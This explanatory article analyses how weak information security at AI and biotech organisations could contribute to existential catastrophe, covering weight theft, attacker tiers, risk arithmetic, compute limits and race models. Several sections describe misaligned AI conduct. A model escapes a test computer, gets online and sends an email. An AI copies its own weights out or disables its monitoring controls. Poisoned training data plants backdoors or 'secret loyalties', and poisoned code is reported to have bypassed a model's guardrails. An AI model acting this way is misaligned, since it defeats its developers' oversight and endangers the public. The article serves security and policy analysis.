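# Information security and existential risk

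## What information security is and why it is linked to existential risk

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that store and carry it, from people who have no right to read, alter or destroy it. Banks and armies practise it mostly for their own sake, because a breach costs them money or gives a rival an edge. Since about 2019, a small group of researchers and funders has argued that information stolen from organisations that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or study dangerous pathogens could help to cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

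The usual definition of information security comes from US law and is repeated in *information security*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Under that definition, information security stops people without permission from getting at information or the systems that hold it, and from using, revealing, disrupting, changing or destroying them. Its three goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability.

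Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. At an AI company, the most obvious failure of confidentiality is a leaked model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. Its examples were language models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

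Integrity means nobody has altered the information without permission. In 2025 a lone security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" planted malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Dave Banerjee imagines a similar attack on a national scale, in which government and industry rewrite years of software because they can no longer tell safe code from poisoned code.

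Availability means that people entitled to information can get it when they need it. AI companies sell access to their models over the internet, so an attacker who knocks out the servers stops every product that depends on them. Availability conflicts with confidentiality because, as RAND pointed out, a model that serves customers online cannot be kept isolated. IAPS expects market forces to take care of availability and thinks integrity gets too little attention.

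### Existential risk and key technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He restated the definition in *Existential Risk* (2013) to refer to "premature" extinction. Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that such a word is needed because humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only in the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

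The requirement that the harm be permanent excludes even very large disasters. Bostrom left out a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, reasoning that humanity could eventually recover from either. By the same standard, the theft of an AI model would not be an existential catastrophe if criminals used the model for fraud, or even if it helped a hostile state black out a country for a month. The theft might qualify if the model let a regime hold power permanently, even if nobody died.

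A key technology is one whose holder could cause or prevent a global catastrophe, or gain lasting power over others. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) the leading candidate, some way ahead of biotechnology. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They single it out because it could also permanently lower the danger, by making possible a stable future with little risk of extinction. It therefore matters a great deal who has AGI first and how careful they are.

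### What an attacker could take or alter

Most writing on AI security is about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. RAND focused on them because a single file contains the result of all the expensive work of building a model. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Once he has computing hardware and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, no one can monitor or restrict what he does. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice.

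Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that let a developer build better systems, are far less bulky than model weights. They exist in code, documents and people's heads. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights give them only one finished model.

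A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

Tampering with training data is a bigger concern than theft. Developers scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so secrecy protects only part of it. *AI security*, a profile of the field by the British career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how poisoned data could plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, or a "secret loyalty" that makes a model work persistently towards an attacker's goals.

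Chip designs also need protection because advanced AI runs on specialised hardware. Ladish and Heim cite the hack of the chip designer NVIDIA by the group Lapsus$, and worry that less cautious developers could use stolen designs to develop their own chips faster. Export bans give countries that cannot buy the chips more reason to steal the designs.

In biology, written information can itself be dangerous. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, give the example of a researcher who studies countermeasures against different pathogens and notes gaps in existing defences so that they can be closed. A bioterrorist could use the same notes to find weaknesses to exploit. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could do harm with it. Because the notes come from desk work, laboratory security would not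 contain them. Jarrah Bloomfield, in a career review for 80,000 Hours, adds the examples of genetic sequences that could help someone engineer a pandemic and the strategy papers of foundations and research groups that work on these risks. Ladish and Heim expect spies to take an interest in AI policy researchers if states believe that those researchers know about systems in development.

### Who might do it

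RAND sorts attackers by what they can spend on a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the scale from the 2024 report:

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional hacker, acting on opportunity | One capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten experienced professionals; an insider has far less, but starts with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
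| Leading state hacking or intelligence service, routine operation | 100 specialists, including in human intelligence and physical entry | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The security levels SL1 to SL5, which recur throughout the debate, match the rows of this table in order, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop the attackers in the first three rows. The last two rows differ partly in how often the operations occur. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 routine operations a year, but only a handful of targets ever face a billion-dollar one.

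An attacker's budget is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are. RAND groups insiders, people who already have legitimate access, with crime syndicates only because defending against either costs about the same. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could get into a company through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees. Ladish and Heim similarly note that teenagers were probably behind both the NVIDIA hack and the 2020 hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts.

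The table has no row for AI systems themselves. A model used inside a company may have wider access than any one employee, and 80,000 Hours warns that a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend could copy its own weights elsewhere or disable the controls meant to monitor it. The profile cites an incident during the training of Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, when the model broke out of an isolated test computer, got online and sent an email. AI systems can also leak information without ill intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files can give restricted material to an employee who is not authorized to see it.

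### Where the claim came from

Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote their 2019 post to recruit. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on global catastrophic risks (the "GCR" in the post's title), but they did not write on its behalf. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security specialist to help the groups it supported, but had not found one.

Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that attackers would increasingly try to steal from leading AI projects. If they succeeded, a malicious or careless actor might be the first to deploy a transformative system. The threat of theft would also intensify races between developers, leaving too little time for safety research. A footnote adds that even a developer with a comfortable lead will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if it trusts that nobody will steal the system meanwhile. Zabel and Muehlhauser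 described this as a common view among people who had studied the question, but conceded that there was much disagreement about the details and the relative size of the risks. They cited no theft from an AI project, and based their argument on reasoning, conversations with people in national security and the experience of a failed search.

Ladish and Heim wrote their follow-up three years later. Ladish was on Anthropic's security team, Heim worked on AI policy at the research group GovAI, and both wrote in a personal capacity. They framed the claim in terms of existential risk and focused more on why defence is hard. For example, the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some degree of access. The core of the Linux operating system alone has over 20 million lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw. They also added a condition, which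 summaries of the argument tend to omit, that states will seek AGI secrets only if they *believe* AGI matters strategically. If states see AGI as too distant to be useful, espionage is a smaller worry, whether or not they are right.

In the discussion below Bloomfield's January 2023 review, one reader asked why organisations with such concerns could not hire ordinary security contractors. A reply described a security chief at a large technology company who, on hearing how much damage a leak from an AI start-up could do to the world, suggested that AI companies buy cyber insurance. Insurance would compensate the company but do nothing for anyone else. This is probably the clearest illustration of why these authors do not expect normal commercial incentives to produce enough security.

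In April 2023 the charity 80,000 Hours made information security one of its priority career paths. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* bases the decision mainly on the danger that hackers could steal instructions for a "super-virus" or the details of a very powerful AI model, so that even careful developers would end up arming reckless people. It is more tentative about whether poor security makes races worse, calling this "plausible".

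Agreement among these sources is weak evidence because they are not independent. Ladish and staff at 80,000 Hours commented on the 2019 post before it was published, Muehlhauser gave feedback on the 2022 post, and Ladish contributed to Bloomfield's review. A few people refined one idea over four years, which is a normal way for an idea to develop.

### The claim and the kinds of evidence for it

The testable claim is that weak protection of a key technology, and of the knowledge needed to build it, raises the probability of an existential catastrophe on balance. The proposed reasons are that weak protection makes reckless or hostile actors more likely to obtain or alter the technology and gives its developers reason to hurry.

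The qualifier "on balance" matters because protection also has downsides, some of which bear on the same catastrophe. 80,000 Hours, though enthusiastic about information security, grants that whoever controls a perfectly secure AI system could use it to seize power globally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society gains or loses when insights that improve AI in general spread widely. A leak that breaks a monopoly might make the world safer. The claim would also fail if thieves usually lacked the hardware and skill to use what they took, or if rivals would have reached the same point on their own within months.

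Nobody can test the claim directly. Bostrom told the journal Global Policy that an existential catastrophe "has never happened in all of human history", so all the evidence concerns earlier steps in the chain from a technology's theft to catastrophe. Arguments can establish whether those steps fit together. Formal models of races and deterrence show what follows if rivals behave as assumed, but not whether real governments and companies behave that way. Past thefts of weapons secrets are real cases with known consequences, but a bomb design is a poor analogy for an AI model file that anyone with enough chips can run. Recorded incidents at AI companies are closer to the subject, but they include only the thefts that somebody noticed and made public, so the best spies are the least likely to appear in them.

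Security reviews compare a company's defences with the attackers in RAND's table, and tests of AI systems measure a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems under controlled conditions. Neither shows how likely a real attacker is to try, or what would follow a successful theft. Estimates of both rest only on forecasts, scenario exercises and the judgement of experts, none of whom has a track record on events of this kind.

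## The argument from theft to catastrophe

A stolen AI model does no harm until someone uses it. For weak security to lead to an existential catastrophe, several other things have to happen afterwards, and some are much less likely than others. Zabel and Muehlhauser described two routes: theft by someone malicious or careless, and haste by a developer who fears theft. Later writers added tampering and AI systems that escape their developers' control by copying themselves. Other researchers had proposed a fifth route some years earlier, involving human minds run as software.

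### Theft by a malicious or careless actor

1. A developer has a system that could cause a global catastrophe or give its holder lasting power.
2. A malicious or careless actor steals it, and better security would have prevented the theft.
3. The thief can run the system on the scale that the harm requires.
4. The thief uses it more dangerously than the developer would have.
5. The thief could not soon have built, bought or downloaded something equivalent.

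A malicious thief can be an existential danger with a system that merely follows orders, whereas a careless thief is one only if the system can cause a disaster that nobody ordered. Ladish and Heim think it can, and say that experts who disagree about much else tend to agree that anyone developing AGI should be extremely cautious. A careless thief also starts at a disadvantage, because the stolen weights come without the staff who tested the model or the monitoring around it.

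States have reasons to steal from AI companies long before AGI exists. Ladish and Heim suggest that a government might want a language model for propaganda or a code-writing model for hacking. They cite China's use of automated propaganda against Taiwan's 2018 elections, and a 2011–2013 campaign in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies. A spy who broke in for such a purpose would already have access to the company's systems when it built something far more powerful.

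It is less clear whether better security would prevent the theft. One commenter on Ladish and Heim's post, who had worked at two of the largest US technology companies, thought no company could keep out a hostile state without help from its own government. If that is right, ordinary improvements will stop criminals and make spying harder, but the most capable thieves will still get in.

The weakest premise is that the thief could not soon have obtained an equivalent model without stealing one. If models anyone can download trail the best private ones by a year, the theft gives the thief a year's advantage. That matters a great deal if the thief can do something irreversible in that year, but hardly at all otherwise.

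### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone steals a dangerous system, and a 50% chance that the thief can run it well enough to matter. If the thief runs it, the chance of an existential catastrophe rises by 3 percentage points. The theft risk adds 0.30 × 0.50 × 3 = 0.45 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe.

| Case | Chance of theft | Chance the thief can run it | Rise in chance of catastrophe | Added risk |
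|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 3 points | 0.45 points |
| Strong security | 10% | 50% | 3 points | 0.15 points |
| Hardly any security | 90% | 50% | 3 points | 1.35 points |
| Thief has few chips | 30% | 10% | 3 points | 0.09 points |
| Thief has plenty of chips | 30% | 90% | 3 points | 0.81 points |
| Thief is careful and was only months behind | 30% | 50% | 0.1 points | 0.015 points |
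| Thief is reckless and was years behind | 30% | 50% | 15 points | 2.25 points |
| Theft breaks up a dangerous monopoly | 30% | 50% | −1 point | −0.15 points |

Halving any one factor halves the answer, but some factors are much less certain than others. The chance of theft varies ninefold in the table, while the rise in the chance of catastrophe varies 150-fold and can even be negative. A review of a company's defences can narrow the first range but not the second. Any figure for the risk from stolen AI therefore mostly reflects someone's opinion of how much theft would raise the chance of catastrophe.

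The 30% also depends on the period it covers. A 7% chance of theft each year comes to about 30% over five years, and nobody can reverse a theft once copies exist.

Averages can also mislead, because the thieves who are best at stealing a system are not necessarily the most dangerous. The starting case could combine two kinds of thief. A state has a 20% chance of stealing the system and a 70% chance of then running it well enough to matter, which would raise the risk by 2 points. A criminal group has a 10% chance of stealing it and a 10% chance of then running it that well, which would raise the risk by 17 points. The state contributes 0.28 points and the criminals 0.17, for the same total of 0.45. Security that kept out only the criminals would remove more than a third of the risk in this example, although criminals account for only one in fifteen of the cases in which a thief gets the system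 working.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, a risk of 0.45 percentage points amounts to 36 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The size of that figure is not evidence that the inputs are right, because inputs chosen to alarm readers could produce the same figure.

### Why computing hardware limits a thief

To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips with enough fast memory to hold all its weights. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and perhaps 16 to leave some working space. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 16 chips would cost about half a million dollars, which a crime syndicate could afford.

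The thief also has to know how the numbers fit together. In a forum thread titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the original poster asked whether thieves might end up with an "inferior bizarro model". One commenter replied that the file would at least list the blocks of numbers and their sizes, probably with useful names, and that some files include details of the design. A thief could test the remaining possibilities to see which produced sensible text. Not knowing the full design is an obstacle for an amateur, but probably not for a state.

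Sixteen chips can run one copy of the model, which handles a limited number of tasks at a time. That may be enough for someone who wants help with a single weapon or break-in. Mass surveillance, replacing thousands of researchers, or selling access to the model would take a large data centre. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He allows an exception for a model that was not previously on sale and offers the best performance for its price.

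Improving a model can take very little hardware or a great deal, depending on the kind of improvement. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Light retraining on 10 million tokens, which might be enough to remove the model's safeguards, would take one chip about 42 hours. Training a successor of the same size from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take a million times as much computation, or roughly 17,000 chips running for 100 days. The developer would also need chips for failed experiments. Some designs use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required.

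So a shortage of chips does little to stop a thief from running a stolen model or making it more dangerous, but it makes keeping up with the developer much harder. The thief has the model but cannot match the developer's spending to train a successor. Within a year or so, the developer may have something much better than the stolen model.

A model that could do AI research might loosen this limit by finding ways to train its successors with less computing power, but testing those ideas would still require chips. A state that already has large data centres and good engineers, however, may lack only the weights.

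### The objection that little research spreads by espionage

Another commenter on Ladish and Heim's post accepted that keeping out state hackers is extremely hard, but doubted that it matters much. The commenter wrote that very little of the research that advances AI passes between researchers through espionage. The commenter gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, since ideas also spread when researchers read each other's papers and change employers.

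If most ideas spread openly, stopping spies will barely slow a rival down. This weakens the case for guarding algorithmic insights in particular, and suggests that a thief would soon have caught up without stealing.

One reply is that the small share of ideas that spies steal may include the most important ones. If a rival learns 95 of every 100 useful ideas from papers and new employees, the leader's advantage consists of the other five, and a spy who steals those five closes the gap. The share of ideas obtained by spying should also rise if companies publish less, as they have reason to do when their work becomes more valuable.

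A second reply is that the objection concerns research, whereas weights are a finished product. A single theft could give a complete system to someone who could not have built it from published papers alone. The commenter seems to have noticed a version of this problem, and added in an edit that "obviously misaligned AIs should not be leaked". Misaligned AIs pursue goals their developers did not intend.

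The replies succeed for weights and for secrets that a company is managing to keep, but they do not support the broader idea that espionage is a main cause of progress in AI. A company whose staff leave for competitors every month would gain little from defending its methods only against foreign spies.

### Haste by a developer who fears theft

1. A leading developer has enough time in hand to test its system properly before release.
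2. It believes that someone may steal the system during the tests.
3. It concludes that releasing the system early is better than waiting.
4. The tests it skips would have caught a fault that leads to catastrophe.

Zabel and Muehlhauser make this argument in their footnote, and it does not require any theft to occur. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its rivals and needs six months for its checks. If nobody can steal the system, the developer can finish its checks and still be six months ahead. If its leaders put the chance of theft at 5% a month, they face about a one-in-four chance that the system will be stolen before the checks are finished, and someone else might then release it untested.

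The argument is weakest where it concludes that early release is better. Releasing a model does not protect it from theft, and probably makes theft easier, because the developer can no longer isolate it. Releasing early helps only if the developer can use the extra months to gain something a thief cannot take, such as loyal customers, a government contract or a military advantage. Some developers will be able to do this, but ordinary competition already gives them a reason to hurry, and the fear of theft may not add much to it.

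Weak security could also slow the race, if the risk of theft makes big investments less attractive. A reader of Ladish and Heim's post wondered whether this helped to explain why nobody was yet spending a billion dollars on training a single model. Another reader replied that film studios and software companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that anyone can copy, and expected AI companies to insure themselves fairly cheaply. The reply is convincing about ordinary commercial models, but it is less clear what a company would do if it expected to lose its whole lead to a thief.

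On this route, the risk depends on what the developer believes about its security. A company that thinks it is safe will test without rushing even if its security is terrible, while a secure company that has just caught a spy may panic and cut its tests short. Good security therefore helps only if the people who set the release date know about it and trust it.

Security techniques might also reduce the pressure to hurry by letting rivals check on each other. Zabel and Muehlhauser report that some researchers hope to use cryptography to let AI projects prove facts about themselves, such as how they are using their computing power. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If each developer could confirm that the others were still testing, none would have to hurry just because it suspected they had stopped. Whether rivals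 behave as this argument assumes is a question for formal models of races.

### Tampering and hidden loyalties

1. An attacker alters a model, its training data or the software around it, and nobody notices.
2. The alteration survives later training and testing.
3. Governments, armed forces or large parts of the economy come to depend on the model.
4. The attacker can use that dependence to do permanent harm.

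The simplest alteration is a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a rare phrase that poisoned training data links to harmful behaviour. The model behaves normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. If the phrase is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-ten-billion chance of finding it. Developers therefore cannot rely on testing the model's answers, though they have better methods than guessing, such as tracing where their data came from or studying the model's internal workings.

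A hidden loyalty is more ambitious, because it needs no trigger. A coding assistant loyal to one faction might write slightly less secure software for everyone else. An assistant that advises officials might play down evidence against that faction. Any single case could pass for an ordinary mistake, and only someone who compared thousands would see a pattern. If the developer used the model to write training data for its successor, the successor might acquire the same loyalty.

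An attacker may also only want to make a model malfunction. A state could corrupt a rival's military model so that it fails in a war, or damage the model that a company uses to monitor its other models. Neither kind of sabotage leads directly to a permanent catastrophe, though a war or an unmonitored AI system might.

An attacker who alters a model does not have to smuggle out terabytes of weights or find a data centre, as a thief would, because the victim runs the altered model at its own expense. A single alteration also reaches every user. A successful hidden loyalty could in effect take the system away from the victim, whereas theft only gives someone else a copy.

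An outsider's hardest task is making the alteration last. Developers retrain and replace their models often, and a loyalty planted through a few poisoned web pages may fade or stop working as intended. The attacker cannot easily check on it without revealing it. An insider who controls training can plant it again in each new model, so I expect the serious version of this threat to come from insiders.

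That creates a conflict with the usual defence against theft, which is to let fewer people near the weights. Fewer people can then steal the model, but each of them has more freedom to alter it. The commenter who doubted that companies could keep out states proposed a rule that helps with both problems. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the largest number of moles the company might have. A company that fears three moles would require four approvals. The rule fails if the company's leaders want the hidden loyalty, because they choose who approves changes.

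### An AI system that copies itself out

1. An AI system pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and a copy outside the company would serve them.
2. The system gets its weights past the company's controls.
3. It finds computers to run on and keeps control of them.
4. The outside copies do permanent harm before anyone shuts them down.

Here the AI system itself steals the model, and it faces the same practical problems as a human thief. At 100 megabits a second, one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send, which gives a watchful company time to notice. AI agents have already left test environments, as Mythos did, but getting online from a test computer is easier than moving a whole model and keeping it running elsewhere.

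If someone steals a misaligned model and runs it without precautions, the model could escape its developer's control even if it never tried to leave. Protection against ordinary theft therefore also guards against part of the risk of escape.

The weakest premise is that the copies find and keep enough hardware. Sixteen rented chips would run one copy of the trillion-weight model above, while the developer might have thousands of chips running the same model and use some of them to search for the runaway copy. That copy would have to earn or steal money for more chips, or take over other people's computers. It might manage this if it were much better at hacking than the defenders were at stopping it.

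A system with such aims might also achieve more by staying where it is. Its developer already supplies the chips and may give it access to company code and the training of its successor. Controls on outgoing data would not stop it from pursuing its aims from inside the company.

### Stolen and hijacked minds

1. Someone learns to run human minds as software.
2. Attackers can break into the computers that run them.
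3. The attackers copy or alter those minds, or seize the computers to run minds of their own.
4. The resulting war or oppression does permanent damage.

A brain emulation would be a software model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan and accurate enough to work essentially as the original does. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the risks of emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

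Anyone with a loyal, skilled emulated hacker could run another copy on every computer the first one captured, and those copies could capture more. Military strength would then depend on skill at breaking into computers. A shortage of chips likewise restrains someone who steals an AI model only as long as they cannot hijack other people's chips.

Emulated minds would also be vulnerable to theft and tampering. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulated person, or copy them without detection. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulated people would fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. Hanson also expects the hardware cost of an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. A thief with a small computer could therefore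 run a stolen mind, but slowly.

Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a single powerful protector because a person who can turn to several independent providers depends less on any one of them. This makes sense as protection against a cruel host but is less convincing as protection against theft, because a mind with backups at five companies can be stolen from any of them.

The first premise is the weakest. Chomanski notes that some philosophers doubt that a software copy of a brain would be conscious, though an unconscious copy that worked just as well could still fight or hack. The practical obstacles are more immediate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Other forms of advanced AI may well arrive first and change the problem completely.

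Eckersley and Sandberg nevertheless thought emulation might be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They tentatively favoured open research if the computers could be secured, since it would then make emulation safer, but warned that openness may be more dangerous than secrecy if computers are bound to remain insecure.

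## How models of races and deterrence treat secrecy

The argument that fear of theft makes developers hurry rests on a guess about how rivals respond to each other. Game theorists have modeled several versions of that guess mathematically. The models cannot show how real companies or governments will behave, but they show which assumptions make a theft dangerous. They also separate stealing a rival's know-how from finding out how far the rival has got.

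### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes will transform the world. Each team has a capability, *c*, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

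A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the laggard has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, the safest level at which it still wins, or 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity *e*.

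Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.2, a laggard has 0.9 and the enmity between them is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the laggard steals enough to reach 1.1, the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The leader still builds the AI first, but much more recklessly. A leader that started 0.8 ahead could lose 0.3 of its lead without raising the chance of disaster, because the remaining 0.5 would still be enough for complete safety.

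The theft also hurts the laggard that commits it, reducing its expected payoff from 0.3 (half of 0.6) to 0.1. To gain from stealing, it would have to finish more than 0.15 ahead of the old leader. In this model, a laggard that cannot steal enough to take the lead should not steal, or should at least make sure that nobody finds out. Real spies do not seem to follow this rule. One likely reason is that a real race involves luck, so a team that is still slightly behind after the theft has a better chance of winning than it had before.

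### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. Their abstract reports that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, but their formulas give a more mixed result. With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. If both the maximum capability and the enmity are halved, the figures become zero, 56% and 42%. Complete ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be better or worse than private knowledge.

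Secrecy affects which teams take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is public, even a strong team is reckless if a rival is close behind.

Theft can change both what a laggard can do and what it knows, so this is not a finding about theft. The table applies the two-team formulas to the same leader and laggard as before. The last two rows go beyond the paper by assuming that the laggard spies on the leader, while the leader suspects nothing and chooses its level of safety as usual.

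| What the teams know | Laggard's capability | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities are public | 0.9 | Leader | 40% |
| Both are public, after a theft | 1.1 | Leader | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 0.9 | Leader | 20% |
| Each knows only its own, after an unnoticed theft | 1.1 | Leader | 20% |
| Laggard secretly learns the leader's capability | 0.9 | Laggard | Just over 50% |
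| Laggard secretly learns it and also steals know-how | 1.1 | Laggard | Just over 30% |

An unnoticed theft leaves the leader's safety at 0.8. But a laggard that spies on the leader's progress can work out exactly how much caution to drop to win. In this example, that knowledge does more harm alone than combined with stolen know-how, because a stronger laggard needs to drop less caution. Which does more harm depends on the gap, though. A laggard at 0.7 would find undercutting the leader's safety too risky even with perfect knowledge, while a theft that took it to 0.9 would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 50%. Test results and release schedules may therefore deserve protection as well as model weights.

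*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% of the time at 10. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. At low decisiveness, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners gains a state little, and a state that can see it is weaker than its rival has no reason to gamble.

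They conclude that states should disclose their capabilities early in a technology's development, while nobody knows what will work, and keep them private near the end. This advice is hard to follow because nobody can measure decisiveness during a race. They suggest treating officials' confidence about rapid progress as a rough sign of decisiveness, but warn that hype alone could persuade states to cut corners for no benefit.

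Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Openness could also speed up a race. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up a US satellite programme he had been content to let run late. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases show that each effect is possible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model, and the missile case involves a successful bluff as much as secrecy.

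One of their extensions applies more directly to stolen weights. A thief who copies a finished model can run it without winning a race, so the thief's carelessness matters as well as the winner's. If both states' precautions count equally towards overall safety, each state puts less into them, because it bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, the safety level each chooses falls by up to 45%.

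In other race models, a bigger lead is not always safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a wide gap between rivals lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. A bitter enemy that has fallen far behind may deploy something dangerous because it has little left to lose, in which case a theft that helped it catch up could make everyone safer. The effect of a wide gap depends largely on whether the rival far behind gives up or gambles. In Armstrong's model it gives up, because no gamble open to it would win.

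In Armstrong's model, each side chooses its level of caution only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm's top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible.

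Restraint works only if each firm can see when the other abandons it. Suppose safety research moves at half of top speed and a firm can hide its newest system for six months. It could gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay makes cheating more attractive and so restraint harder to sustain. On this account, a spy who reported a rival's true progress might help sustain restraint, which is the opposite of the spy's effect in the table. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down again when they see that the other has. Their result also requires both firms to recognise the danger, and a firm that thinks disaster unlikely will race however much it can see.

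### Openness about code, data, capabilities and goals

A company can publish its safety methods while keeping its code secret. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered different kinds of openness separately. He judged each mainly by its effect on whether developers could control advanced AI and whether the people who controlled it would use it for the common good.

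Bostrom worried most about the publication of scientific ideas and source code, because it lets more competitors get close to the front. A developer with many close rivals might have to skip its final safety work or give up its lead to someone less careful. It also couldn't use a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower without falling behind. But Bostrom thought that a developer known to share its work might calm its competitors, who would expect to benefit even if they lost. Theft also helps the thief catch up, but it doesn't create this goodwill.

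This conclusion depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it is decades away, today's ideas will have spread by then whether or not they are published now, so openness does little harm. A developer could publish its work now and keep later work secret. But a promise to share will not reassure anyone who fears a monopoly if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment.

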